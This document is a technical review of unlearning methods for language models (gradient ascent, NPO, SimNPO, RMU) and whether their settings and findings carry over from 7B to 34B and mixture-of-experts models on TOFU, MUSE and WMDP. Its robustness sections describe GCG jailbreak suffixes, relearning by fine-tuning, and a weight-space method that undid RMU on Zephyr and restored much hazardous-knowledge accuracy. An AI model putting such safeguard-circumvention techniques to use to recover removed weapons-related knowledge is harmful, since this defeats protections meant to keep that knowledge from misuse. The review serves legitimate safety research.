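# Transfer of Unlearning Methods and Hyperparameters Across Language Model Sizes

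## Unlearning methods, their settings and what transfer between sizes means

Unlearning means changing a trained model, or the way it runs, so that it behaves as if it had not learned chosen data. Large language models are neural networks that predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and they memorise some of their training text. The exact way to remove data is to retrain the model from scratch without it. This gives the right behaviour by definition but takes far too much compute to repeat for every removal request, so researchers look for a short extra training run that produces a model close to the retrained one.

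Privacy law was the original motive for unlearning. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) cites the European GDPR and the California Consumer Privacy Act, which both give people a right to request deletion of their personal data. Copyright raises a similar problem when a model can recite a novel or a news article. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is concerned with knowledge about weapons. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous questions, but the knowledge stays in the model, and a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the refusal) can bring it out. Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself, so that even a jailbroken model cannot supply it.

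### Benchmarks

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, represents the privacy case with 200 invented author profiles, each with 20 question-and-answer pairs. A researcher fine-tunes a model on all the profiles, then tries to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of them in tasks known as Forget01, Forget05 and Forget10. The main score, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one that was never trained on the removed authors. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. A score of 0.99 means that the test detected no difference between the two models, not that 99% of the knowledge is gone. The comparison needs a retrained model of the same size, so each new size adds a training run before unlearning starts.

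MUSE covers copyright and uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books as the text to remove. It measures verbatim recall, knowledge of the content, and how easily an outsider could detect that the text was in the training data. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of 3,668 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Unlearning on WMDP aims to lower accuracy towards 25%, the level of random guessing, and no retrained model serves as a reference. Evaluations usually pair WMDP with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, to check utility, meaning performance on everything the model was meant to keep.

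Nearly all of this work uses models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters (the learned numbers whose count is the model's size), partly because the benchmarks come with 7B models. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used Llama-2-7B-chat for TOFU, Llama-2-7B and ICLM-7B for MUSE, and Zephyr-7B for WMDP. The MUSE starting models were available to download. Researchers who want to compare their results with published scores use the same models.

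Cost is the other factor. Zhang and colleagues ran all their TOFU experiments on two A100 GPUs, but a full comparison needs a run for every combination of method, forget-set size, random seed and candidate setting. The weights of a 70B model alone take up more than one A100.

Li and colleagues tried three rival methods on Zephyr-7B and never ran them on their larger models because the results were poor. A method that does badly at 7B may therefore never be tested at any other size. In 2026, Di Gennaro and colleagues still described the role of model size as "under-explored".

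### The losses

An unlearning run starts from two collections of text. The forget set holds the data whose influence should go, and the retain set holds data on which behaviour should stay the same. Most methods minimise a weighted sum:

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \text{retain weight} \times L_{\text{retain}}$$

The user picks the retain weight. In most methods the retain loss is the ordinary training loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, averaged over the retain set, where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the text that follows it, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability the model gives to all of $y$ after $x$.

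Gradient ascent (GA) turns ordinary training round. Training lowers the loss on a text; GA raises it on the forget set, which is the same as minimising

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}$ is the average over the forget set. Plain GA has no retain loss. Gradient difference (GradDiff) adds one:

$$L_{\text{GradDiff}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big] + \text{retain weight} \times \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

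*Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) treats GradDiff as the baseline on which later methods build. GradDiff's weakness is its forget term. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the optimiser can always reduce the loss further by damaging the model more. Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse, in which utility drops to zero, forget quality briefly improves and then drops too, and the output turns to gibberish. On Forget01, GA's forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then fell sharply.

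Their remedy is negative preference optimization (NPO), which compares the current model with the original one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Let $r = \pi_\theta(y|x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ be the ratio of the two probabilities for a forget text. The loss is then

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log(1 + r^{\beta})\big]$$

This loss cannot go below zero. Differentiating it gives the GA gradient multiplied by a weight,

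$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

which equals 1 when the run begins and shrinks as the text becomes less likely than it was under the original model. The number $\beta$ sets how fast it shrinks, and as $\beta$ approaches zero NPO turns back into GA.

For example, suppose a forget-set answer is one token long and has an original probability of 0.8, and unlearning repeatedly cuts that probability tenfold. GA's gradient with respect to the token's logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability, has a magnitude of one minus the current probability. NPO multiplies that gradient by $W$.

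| Current probability | GA push | NPO push, β = 1 | NPO push, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| 0.008 | 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.77 |
| 0.0008 | 1.00 | 0.0020 | 0.67 |

GA pushes hardest when the answer's probability is already near zero, and it keeps pushing. With β = 1, NPO has almost stopped by the last row. With β = 0.1, it still behaves much like GA, but real answers have more than one token, and the token probabilities multiply. If every token of a 50-token answer falls to 40% of its original probability, the ratio for the whole answer is about 10⁻²⁰, and even β = 0.1 gives a weight of 0.02. How quickly NPO's push fades therefore depends on both β and answer length.

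Zhang and colleagues also proved a version of this for a simple logistic-regression model. The distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to learning rate times number of steps under GA, but only with the logarithm of that product under NPO. Doubling the learning rate therefore doubles the distance under GA but adds comparatively little under NPO, which is a reason to expect GA to suffer more when someone reuses a learning rate on a model it does not suit. NPO's protection is weaker at the start of a run. Fan and colleagues observed that $W$ is near 1 for almost all forget text during the first epoch (one pass through the data), and that NPO loses more utility in the early epochs than their alternative.

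That alternative, SimNPO, drops the reference model and divides by the length of the text:

$$L_{\text{SimNPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log(1 + e^{\beta s + \gamma})\big]$$

Here $s$ is the average log-probability per token, which is $\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$ divided by the number of tokens in $y$, and $\gamma$ is a margin that, when positive, requires stronger forgetting. Fan and colleagues found that $\gamma = 0$ gave the best balance and used that value. The gradient now weakens as the average probability per token falls, and it no longer depends on the original model's probabilities. On Forget05 with the 7B Llama, SimNPO reached a forget quality of 0.99, against 0.79 for NPO, at nearly equal utility (0.58 and 0.57).

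Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced alongside WMDP, works on activations instead of output probabilities. Activations are the vectors that each layer of the network passes to the next. RMU picks one layer, the unlearn layer, and pulls its activations on forget text towards a fixed random vector while holding its activations on retain text where they were:

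$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\lVert h(t) - c\,u\rVert^2\Big]$$

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\lVert h(t) - h_{\text{orig}}(t)\rVert^2\Big]$$

The sum runs over the $n$ tokens of a passage. The vector $h(t)$ is the activation at the unlearn layer for token $t$, and $h_{\text{orig}}(t)$ is the corresponding activation in a frozen copy of the original model. The vector $u$ is a random unit vector that stays fixed throughout the run, and the steering coefficient $c$ sets the target's length. Li and colleagues report that lengthening an early layer's activations on hazardous text makes them hard for later layers to process. They compute both losses at the unlearn layer only and update the weights of that layer and the two before it, which saves memory on larger models.

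### The settings a user must choose

| Method | Settings |
|---|---|
| GA | learning rate, number of steps |
| GradDiff | learning rate, number of steps, retain weight |
| NPO | learning rate, number of steps, retain weight, β |
| SimNPO | learning rate, number of steps, retain weight, β, γ |
| RMU | unlearn layer, which layers to update, steering coefficient, retain weight, learning rate, number of steps |

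The retain text is also a setting. Li and colleagues collected retain sets from biology and computing, but found that RMU worked better with unrelated Wikipedia text, because retain data too close to the forget data retaught the model the removed knowledge. With the Wikipedia text, however, the model lost accuracy on neighbouring MMLU subjects such as virology and computer security.

These settings vary even at a fixed model size. Fan and colleagues searched SimNPO's β between 1.5 and 3.5 for Forget05, between 2.5 and 5.5 for Forget10, and between 0.5 and 1.0 on MUSE, all with 7B models. Their retain weights for SimNPO ranged from 0.05 to 0.25 on TOFU, but they fixed the weight at 5 on WMDP. For NPO on the same TOFU tasks, they used a β of 0.05 to 0.2 and a retain weight of 0.5 to 1.5. A difference in the best setting between a 7B and a 34B model could therefore come from size, the task or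 the model's training history, and studies that compare unrelated models cannot separate these factors.

### Robustness tests

A low score on forget questions may mean only that the model has stopped giving the answer. Robustness tests check whether someone can still extract that answer from the model.

Relearning is fine-tuning the unlearned model on a little data to see whether the removed knowledge returns. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned on a fifth of the Forget05 set for up to three epochs and tracked how fast forget quality fell. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the model's activations to test whether the right answer can be read from them. Li and colleagues trained probes at every layer on half of the biology and cyber questions in WMDP and tested them on the other half. Adversarial prompts are either hand-written jailbreaks or found by an automated search such as GCG,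 which adjusts a string of tokens step by step until the model complies.

Researchers disagree about which attacks unlearning should have to withstand. Li and colleagues leave relearning out of their threat model because a company serving a closed model can always run the unlearning last, just before release to users. That argument fails once the weights are public, as they concede. Wang and colleagues tested unlearning metrics on Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B and found that relearning distorted scores more than any other attack they tried. The most stable metric was extraction strength, which is based on how much of the start of an answer a user must supply before the model completes the rest word for word.

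### What grows with the model

The most obvious difference between model sizes is depth. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers and Llama 2 70B has 80. An unlearn layer of 7 has a relative depth (layer number divided by number of layers) of 0.22 in the 7B model and 0.09 in the 70B model, where keeping the same relative depth would mean using layer 17 or 18. RMU usually updates three layers, which is 9% of the layers in the 7B model and 4% in the 70B model.

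Width, the number of entries in each activation vector, doubles from 4,096 to 8,192 between those same two models. RMU's target has a fixed length, so its typical entry is the steering coefficient divided by the square root of the width. A coefficient of 10 gives entries of about 0.16 in the narrow model and 0.11 in the wide one. The activation norm, which is the length of the activation vector, can change too. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) found in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that RMU's forget loss fails to converge when that norm exceeds the steering coefficient. A different norm also changes the size of the forget loss, so the retain weight that the user balanced against it may no longer be suitable.

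For GA, GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO, the learning rate is the setting that may not transfer between model sizes. AdamW, the optimiser that Zhang and colleagues used, rescales updates so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate per step, regardless of the gradient's size. If a model has ten times as many weights and each moves the same amount, it ends up about three times as far from its starting point in Euclidean distance. Whether this does three times the damage has to be tested, since a larger model may also tolerate a larger move.

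Larger models also memorise fine-tuning text more strongly, as Di Gennaro and colleagues measured, and this is a particular problem for NPO. Fan and colleagues demonstrated the problem at a single size. They trained a 7B Llama on only half of the Forget05 authors, then applied unlearning to both halves together. NPO ended with a forget quality of 0.00 on the memorised half and 0.47 on the other, while SimNPO scored 0.70 on both. NPO weights each text by how far its probability has fallen from its original value, so the weight on a text that started with a very high probability shrinks while the model can still recall it. If 70B models memorise the forget set as strongly as this model memorised its half, an NPO β chosen at 7B could make unlearning stop too soon, and it would be natural to try more steps or a smaller β.

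### Three meanings of transfer

"This method transfers to larger models" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest.

Transfer can mean that the same hyperparameter values work at different model sizes. For example, someone might tune NPO on Llama-2-7B, copy the learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and every other setting to a 70B model, and get similar forgetting at similar utility. We call this settings transfer. Practitioners would most like this kind of transfer because it removes the need for a search on the larger model, where searching takes the most compute. It is also the easiest kind to test, since it needs only one run per size. RMU seems least likely to transfer this way, because its unlearn layer and steering coefficient depend so directly on the model's shape.

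Rule transfer is a weaker claim, that the same tuning rule works across sizes but yields new numbers. One such rule is "Use the same relative depth". Another is Adaptive RMU, a variant in which Dang and colleagues set the steering coefficient from the activation norm of the forget text, so that it adapts to the layer. Rerunning the whole grid search would trivially count as a rule, but a useful rule has to take much less compute than the search it replaces.

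Conclusion transfer means that a finding at one model size also holds at another. For example, SimNPO beat NPO on Forget05 at 7B, and that conclusion transfers if SimNPO also beats NPO at 70B. A conclusion can transfer even if every β and learning rate needs changing, and it can fail to transfer even if none does. Testing this properly takes more work than copying settings, because both methods need a fair amount of tuning at the new size. If GA reduces a 70B model to gibberish at a learning rate taken from 7B, the learning rate may be the cause, so the run is poor evidence about GA.

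The reverse mistake, judging a transfer successful when it isn't, is harder to spot. Copied settings could lower a large model's WMDP accuracy to chance and leave its MMLU accuracy intact, just as at 7B, even if a few epochs of relearning would bring the knowledge back. Relearning therefore has to be tested again at the larger size.

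## RMU on a 7B, a 34B and a mixture-of-experts model

Li and colleagues introduced RMU and ran it on three chat models: Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B. Zephyr-7B is a fine-tuned version of Mistral AI's Mistral-7B. Yi-34B, developed by 01.AI, has 34.4 billion parameters, according to the Center for AI Safety's model card for the unlearned version, *Yi 34B Chat RMU*. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, led the work on RMU.

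Mixtral, also from Mistral AI, is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains eight feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to two of them. Mixtral has 47B parameters but uses only about 13B of them per token. It therefore needs more memory than Yi-34B but less computation per token.

The forget text was the biology papers that the WMDP question writers had drawn on, plus GitHub passages about offensive security. Training alternated between biology and cybersecurity updates. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. WMDP's chemistry questions therefore give a rough check on unintended damage.

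### Settings for each model

| | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 60 | 32 |
| Unlearn layer | 7 | 15 | 7 |
| Relative depth | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Updated layers | 5–7 | 13–15 | 5–7 |
| Steering coefficient | 6.5 | 300 | 300 |
| Retain weight | 1,200 | 350 | 1,600 |
| Steps | not stated in the paper | not stated in the paper | not stated in the paper |
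| Learning rate | not stated in the paper | not stated in the paper | not stated in the paper |

Li and colleagues searched for the unlearn layer from the third layer to the last and tried 150, 300 and 500 gradient updates, but they do not report which number of updates they chose for any model. The Yi-34B run probably lasted 300 or 500, because a plot of the model's activations during training shows the norm on forget text rising sharply after about 200 updates. Within the updated layers, they trained only the feed-forward blocks, which they believed store the model's knowledge.

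The table lists the final tuned settings for each model. Li and colleagues don't report a run that used Zephyr's settings on Yi-34B, or how scores changed around the values they chose. A coefficient of 300 might be the only one that works on Yi-34B, or 100 and 1,000 might have done just as well. These experiments therefore don't test whether settings transfer, although the 46-fold spread in the coefficient suggests that they may not transfer reliably.

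The unlearn layers do fit a rule of constant relative depth. The search selected layer 15 for Yi-34B, whereas layer 7, copied from Zephyr, would have been at a relative depth of 0.12, about half of Zephyr's value. But Zephyr and Mixtral have the same number of layers, so the evidence for the rule covers only two model depths, and a layer a few places higher or lower might have scored about as well.

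The coefficient is harder to explain. The typical entry in RMU's random target is about 0.10 for Zephyr and 4.7 for Mixtral. Depth and width cannot explain this gap, because both models have 32 layers and activation vectors of 4,096 entries, and Li and colleagues steered both at layer 7. Dang and colleagues later tied the coefficient to the activation norm, which is the idea behind Adaptive RMU.

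Part of the gap may also come from how RMU was developed. Li and colleagues first released a method called CUT, which steered activations on hazardous text towards those of a novice. They then found that the benefit came from making the activations longer, not from the steering direction, so they switched to random vectors of the same length as CUT's. RMU's coefficients may have kept some of CUT's scale.

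The retain weight shows no pattern with model size. It rose by a third on Mixtral and fell by more than two thirds on Yi-34B, so the three values don't give a starting point for tuning a fourth model. It also didn't rise in proportion to the forget loss, as keeping the two balanced might require. The forget loss is a squared distance, so a target 46 times longer can make it roughly 2,000 times larger at the start of training.

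### Scores before and after

The next table gives accuracy in per cent, except for MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation that GPT-4 grades.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP-Cyber | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| WMDP-Chem (not targeted) | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
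| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU computer security | 65 → 45 | 84 → 46 | 80 → 58 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50 → 49 | 63 → 57 | 64 → 67 |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 → 7.10 | 7.65 → 7.59 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

The larger models started with higher WMDP accuracy and ended at nearly the same level as the 7B, so the share of above-chance accuracy that RMU removed is a fairer comparison. On biology, RMU removed 84% for Zephyr, 89% for Yi-34B and 82% for Mixtral. On cybersecurity, it removed 83%, 84% and 79%. With separate tuning for each model, the main conclusion from 7B held at 34B, which was that RMU brought WMDP accuracy close to chance while lowering MMLU by one or two points.

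After RMU, Mixtral scored slightly higher than the other two models on both subjects. A mixture-of-experts model could resist RMU better because a forget passage only trains the experts that the router picks for it. But Mixtral's lead over Yi-34B on biology is 3.3 points, and with 1,273 questions the standard error on each score is about 1.3 points. Li and colleagues report one score per model and no variation across random seeds, so the gap may be noise.

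The MMLU average does not show most of the damage because it covers 57 subjects, so a model can lose all its knowledge of two of them while the average barely moves. Yi-34B lost 35 points on virology and 38 on computer security, compared with 27 and 20 for Zephyr and 16 and 22 for Mixtral. RMU erased Yi-34B's 19-point lead over Zephyr in computer security, a subject its users might well need.

Results from three unrelated models can't show that RMU does more collateral damage in larger models, and Mixtral, which has the most parameters in total, lost the least accuracy on virology. The damage can depend as much on the topic removed as on the model. In separate runs on Zephyr, Li and colleagues used RMU to remove economics, law or physics from MMLU and measured accuracy on related subjects that the model should have retained. Accuracy on econometrics fell 4 points after they removed economics,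 while accuracy on jurisprudence fell 34 points after they removed law.

Accuracy fell less on subjects further from the target. College computer science has only 100 questions, so Mixtral's gain of three questions and even Yi-34B's loss of six are within the noise. The loss of about five points on college biology is harder to dismiss as noise because it appeared in both Zephyr and Yi-34B, although that test is small too.

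MT-Bench scores fell by 0.23 on Zephyr, 0.06 on Yi-34B and 0.13 on Mixtral. The smallest model lost the most, which is mildly encouraging for larger ones. But the drops are small, and without repeated runs we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models rather than the grading.

### The rival methods stayed at 7B

Li and colleagues compared RMU with three other methods, all on Zephyr. LLMU combines gradient ascent with a loss that trains the model towards random answers. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to disagree with the original on forget text and to agree with it on retain text. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) shrinks the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

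| Test on Zephyr-7B | No unlearning | LLMU | SCRUB | SSD | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 63.7 | 59.5 | 43.8 | 50.2 | 31.2 |
| WMDP-Cyber | 44.0 | 39.5 | 39.3 | 35.0 | 28.2 |
| MMLU | 58.1 | 44.7 | 51.2 | 40.7 | 57.1 |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 1.00 | 1.43 | 5.48 | 7.10 |

LLMU did worst, lowering biology accuracy by only four points and MMLU by 13, and leaving a model that could not hold a conversation. Li and colleagues then dropped all three other methods and ran only RMU on Yi-34B and Mixtral.

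This was a reasonable way to save compute. The grids they list for the rival methods come to 36 combinations for LLMU, at least 18 for SCRUB and 36 for SSD, so repeating the search on a 34B model would have meant about 90 more training runs. But the decision assumes that a negative result transfers, which is a kind of conclusion transfer, and nobody tested that assumption.

Whether the assumption is safe depends on why the methods failed. SCRUB and SSD were first developed for image classifiers. Li and colleagues suggest that SCRUB struggled because it works poorly without most of the training examples that taught the model the unwanted knowledge. They had only a sample of relevant papers and code, and would have had the same sample at 34B, so a larger model would not have solved that problem.

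It is less clear how LLMU would perform at 34B. Its starting settings came from experiments on Llama 2 7B, and it relies mainly on gradient ascent, which is sensitive to the learning rate. A larger model might have tolerated gradient ascent better or collapsed sooner. The results support the claim that RMU works at 34B, but not that it beats LLMU there.

### Which robustness test ran at which size

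| Test | Model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | more than one size | slightly better than chance |
| Adversarial prompts (GCG) | Yi-34B only | no usable answer after 2,500 steps |
| Fine-tuning on the forget text | Mistral-7B only, with CUT | cybersecurity accuracy recovered |
| 122 withheld biology questions | Zephyr-7B only | accuracy similar to WMDP-Bio, before and after |

Probing is the only attack that Li and colleagues ran at more than one model size. They report probe accuracy just above chance for both subjects at every size they probed, and conclude that RMU does more than hide the knowledge.

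There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, RMU does not change the layers below the ones it updates, so a probe on those layers gets the same activations as in the original model and cannot measure unlearning. Second, the probes were weak. Half of the biology set is about 640 questions, while an activation vector has 4,096 entries in Zephyr and 7,168 in Yi-34B. A linear classifier with more inputs than training examples can fit its training questions perfectly and still do poorly on new ones. This problem gets worse as models get wider, so a low probe score is weaker evidence of unlearning on a large model than on a small one.

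To test RMU against adversarial prompts, Li and colleagues took one question from the biology set and one from the cybersecurity set, and reworded them so that the original Yi-34B refused to answer. They then used GCG to search for a 20-token suffix that would make the model begin its reply with a chosen phrase. GCG jailbroke the original model within 50 steps on both questions. The unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took over seven hours on an A100 GPU. On the biology question, it produced the first few words of the target phrase and then repeated "more".

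Li and colleagues call this experiment qualitative, which is fair for two prompts. GCG is also better suited to attacking refusal than RMU. A model that refuses can still produce the answer once GCG gets it past the first words, but RMU scrambles the activations themselves, so getting the first words right does not help much. The test does show that this attack, which easily beat Yi-34B's refusal training, did not beat RMU at 34B. Li and colleagues did not report the same attack on Zephyr or Mixtral, so the result cannot be compared across model sizes.

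In the fine-tuning test, by contrast, accuracy on WMDP-Cyber recovered. Li and colleagues used Zephyr's base model, Mistral-7B, because Zephyr's earlier instruction training made it hard to fine-tune on plain text. They unlearned Mistral-7B, then fine-tuned it on the cybersecurity forget text until the loss levelled off. The test used CUT, the first version of the method, and gave the attacker the same text used for unlearning, which is a generous assumption. Still, Li and colleagues draw the same conclusion for RMU.

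RMU's one clear failure was at 7B, and its one success against adversarial prompts was at 34B. These results don't show that RMU is more robust in the larger model, because the two sizes faced different attacks. Li and colleagues did not fine-tune Yi-34B or Mixtral after unlearning, leaving relearning tests on larger models to other researchers.

### Inside the released Zephyr model

On the benchmark's web page, where they described CUT, Li and colleagues wrote that unlearning methods "remove hazardous knowledge from the model altogether". In their paper, they are more cautious and write that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three layers.

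In 2024, researchers spent a few days examining the internals of the released model, the Center for AI Safety's *Zephyr RMU*, and found evidence for both descriptions. They ran the original and unlearned Zephyr on the same hazardous prompts and compared activations at the last token. The activations matched until the output of layer 7, the unlearn layer, where they diverged sharply and the unlearned model's activation norm jumped. In effect, RMU had trained the model to add a large junk vector to its activations whenever it was given hazardous text, and the later layers could not process the result properly.

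To remove the junk, the researchers averaged the difference between the two models' activations, which gave them one direction for biology and one for cybersecurity. They then ran the unlearned model while deleting any component along those directions at every layer, with no further training. The model became coherent again, and the gap between the unlearned and original models' scores closed by about 71% on WMDP-Bio and 45% on WMDP-Cyber. Based on Li and colleagues' scores, that would put Zephyr back at about 54% on biology and 35% on cybersecurity.

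This also explains how the probes could score near chance even if the model still held much of the knowledge. A probe reads what a layer computes for a particular question. If the junk vector stops the later layers from working out the answer, the answer never appears in their activations, although the weights that could produce it are still there. Removing the vector lets those weights work again.

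The unlearned model did not retain all of the original's hazardous knowledge, or at least not in a form that this intervention could recover. When asked for a mutation that makes influenza resistant to a common antiviral drug, the original Zephyr named one, while the repaired model answered in fluent English that no such mutation was known. The researchers guess that RMU redirected neurons that used to help with hazardous questions, so that they now produce junk, and deleting the junk doesn't restore their original output. The researchers' first experiments on this were inconclusive.

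The repair requires access to the weights, and this version also requires the original model for comparison. A customer using a model through an API could not do it, so it falls outside Li and colleagues' main threat model. For models with open weights, this attack takes fewer resources than fine-tuning.

Nobody appears to have published the same analysis for Yi-34B or Mixtral. Most outside interest has gone to the small model. One listing by the Center for AI Safety showed 201 downloads for the unlearned Zephyr, 26 for the unlearned Mixtral and 4 for the unlearned Yi-34B. The original and unlearned versions of Yi-34B are both public, so repeating the analysis on them would mostly require enough GPU memory.

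There is some reason to expect a similar result. In Li and colleagues' plot, Yi-34B's activation norm rises sharply on forget text, much as Zephyr's does, and RMU left 57 of Yi-34B's 60 layers unchanged. The recoverable share is much harder to guess. Even within Zephyr it was 71% for one subject and 45% for the other, and Yi-34B had a steering coefficient 46 times larger than Zephyr's and a far lower retain weight.

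## Why RMU's layer and steering coefficient differ between models

Li and colleagues tuned RMU separately for three models and got steering coefficients of 6.5, 300 and 300, but did not explain the difference. Dang and colleagues looked for the cause within one model, Zephyr-7B. They varied only the unlearn layer, from 3 to 31, and kept the steering coefficient at 6.5, the retain weight at 1,200, the learning rate at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and the number of steps at 500.

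RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 and failed at layers 11 to 31 because the activation norm on forget text differs between them. In the early layers, the norm starts below 6.5 and rises steeply towards it during training, so the forget loss converges. From layer 11 onwards, the norm is already above 6.5 before training and hardly changes, and the forget loss never converges.

The right steering coefficient therefore depends on the unlearn layer. Testing every layer with one fixed coefficient will make RMU look ineffective in late layers, when part of the problem may be that the coefficient was too small for those layers.

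### Why the target has to be longer than the activation

Dang and colleagues observed that RMU fails when the activation is longer than its target, but they did not derive this result. A likely reason is that RMU updates only three layers, and their output is added to what earlier layers have already put into the activation. These layers can easily add the same vector to every forget token, but to shrink the activation they must cancel what is already there. This is hard because the existing content differs from token to token, and because ordinary text contains much of it too, so the retain loss penalises the change.

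Suppose the updated layers can only add a multiple of the random direction $u$ to the activation, which starts at right angles to $u$ with norm $n$. The forget loss then starts at $n^2 + c^2$ and can't fall below $n^2$.

| Steering coefficient ÷ activation norm | Share of the forget loss that training can remove | Cosine between activation and $u$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.71 |
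| 2 | 80% | 0.89 |
| 5 | 96% | 0.98 |

This geometry is simplified, but it fits the measurements. With a coefficient of half the norm, the activation becomes only 12% longer, much like the norms that barely changed in Zephyr's later layers. At layer 7, Dang and colleagues found that as the coefficient increased, the cosine between forget activations and the random direction approached 1 and WMDP accuracy fell faster. However, MMLU accuracy also dropped significantly at large coefficients, so the coefficient has an upper limit as well as a lower one.

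The alignment may also explain why GCG failed against the unlearned Yi-34B. GCG chooses which tokens to swap using the gradient of its loss with respect to each prompt token. If every hazardous prompt produces nearly the same vector at the unlearn layer, swapping a token changes almost nothing in later layers, and the gradient is close to zero. Dang and colleagues derived this and cited Li and colleagues' result as support, without running an attack of their own. If they are right, a coefficient that is too small for a new model reduces both robustness and forgetting, because the activations still vary from prompt to prompt.

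### The noise-sensitivity argument

Dang and colleagues also asked how hard RMU has to push at different depths. They treated the change that RMU makes to an activation as noise and measured how much of it reaches later layers. Let $\hat h$ be the average activation on forget text at some layer, $\xi$ a fixed noise vector, and $g$ everything the network does between that layer and a later one. The noise sensitivity is

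$$\Phi = \frac{\lVert g(\hat h + \xi) - g(\hat h)\rVert^2}{\lVert g(\hat h)\rVert^2}$$

It is the size of the disturbance relative to the undisturbed output. A high value means that a small perturbation can greatly change the output.

In the original Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, sensitivity to noise fell with depth, so a deeper unlearn layer needs a larger steering coefficient. The sensitivity curves also differed between the three models, so a coefficient tuned on one model may be wrong for another of the same size.

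The derivation that accompanies these measurements is less useful for choosing a coefficient. Under its linear approximation of the later layers, a larger coefficient goes with closer alignment to the random direction, but Dang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not directly answer how large the coefficient should be. The evidence for scaling the coefficient with depth comes from the sensitivity curves and the sweep over Zephyr's layers.

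### What width predicts

A model's activation norm should depend partly on its width. If the entries in the activation vector keep the same typical size, the norm grows with the square root of the width.

If a typical activation entry is 0.05 (a made-up value), the activation norm in a model with a width of 4,096 is 0.05 × 64 = 3.2, and a coefficient of 6.5 is about twice the norm. At a width of 8,192, the norm is 0.05 × 90.5 = 4.5, and the same coefficient is only 1.4 times the norm. By the reasoning behind the table above, the share of the forget loss that training can remove falls from about 80% to 67%. Raising the coefficient to 9.2 would restore the original ratio.

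Greater width therefore justifies only a slightly higher coefficient in larger models. For Yi-34B, which has a width of 7,168, the same arithmetic gives a coefficient of about 8.6, but Li and colleagues used 300. The calculation also assumes that typical entries have the same size in every model, which is false, as the comparison with GPT-2 below shows.

### Adaptive RMU

Adaptive RMU replaces the fixed coefficient with a multiple of the norm that the model already has. A run goes as follows:

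1. The user picks an unlearn layer and a multiple.
2. A frozen copy of the original model processes a forget passage, and the code records the activation norm at the unlearn layer.
3. The norm times the multiple becomes the length of the random target for that passage.
4. Training proceeds as in RMU, with the same retain loss and the same three updated layers.

The target length now varies by passage and is automatically greater in layers where activations are longer. The code can store each norm the first time it processes a passage, so the method adds almost no computation. Dang and colleagues tried multipliers of 2, 3, 5 and 10 and reported results for 5.

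On Zephyr-7B at layer 7, RMU lowered accuracy from 63.7% to 28.8% on WMDP biology, from 43.5% to 28.8% on WMDP cybersecurity, and from 58.1% to 56.8% on MMLU. Adaptive RMU lowered biology to 23.7%, cybersecurity to 26.5% and MMLU to 55.0%, so it unlearned more but lost about two more points on MMLU. The biology gain is modest given the variation between runs, since Li and colleagues got 31.2% from RMU with the same layer, coefficient and retain weight, 2.4 points above Dang and colleagues' 28.8%.

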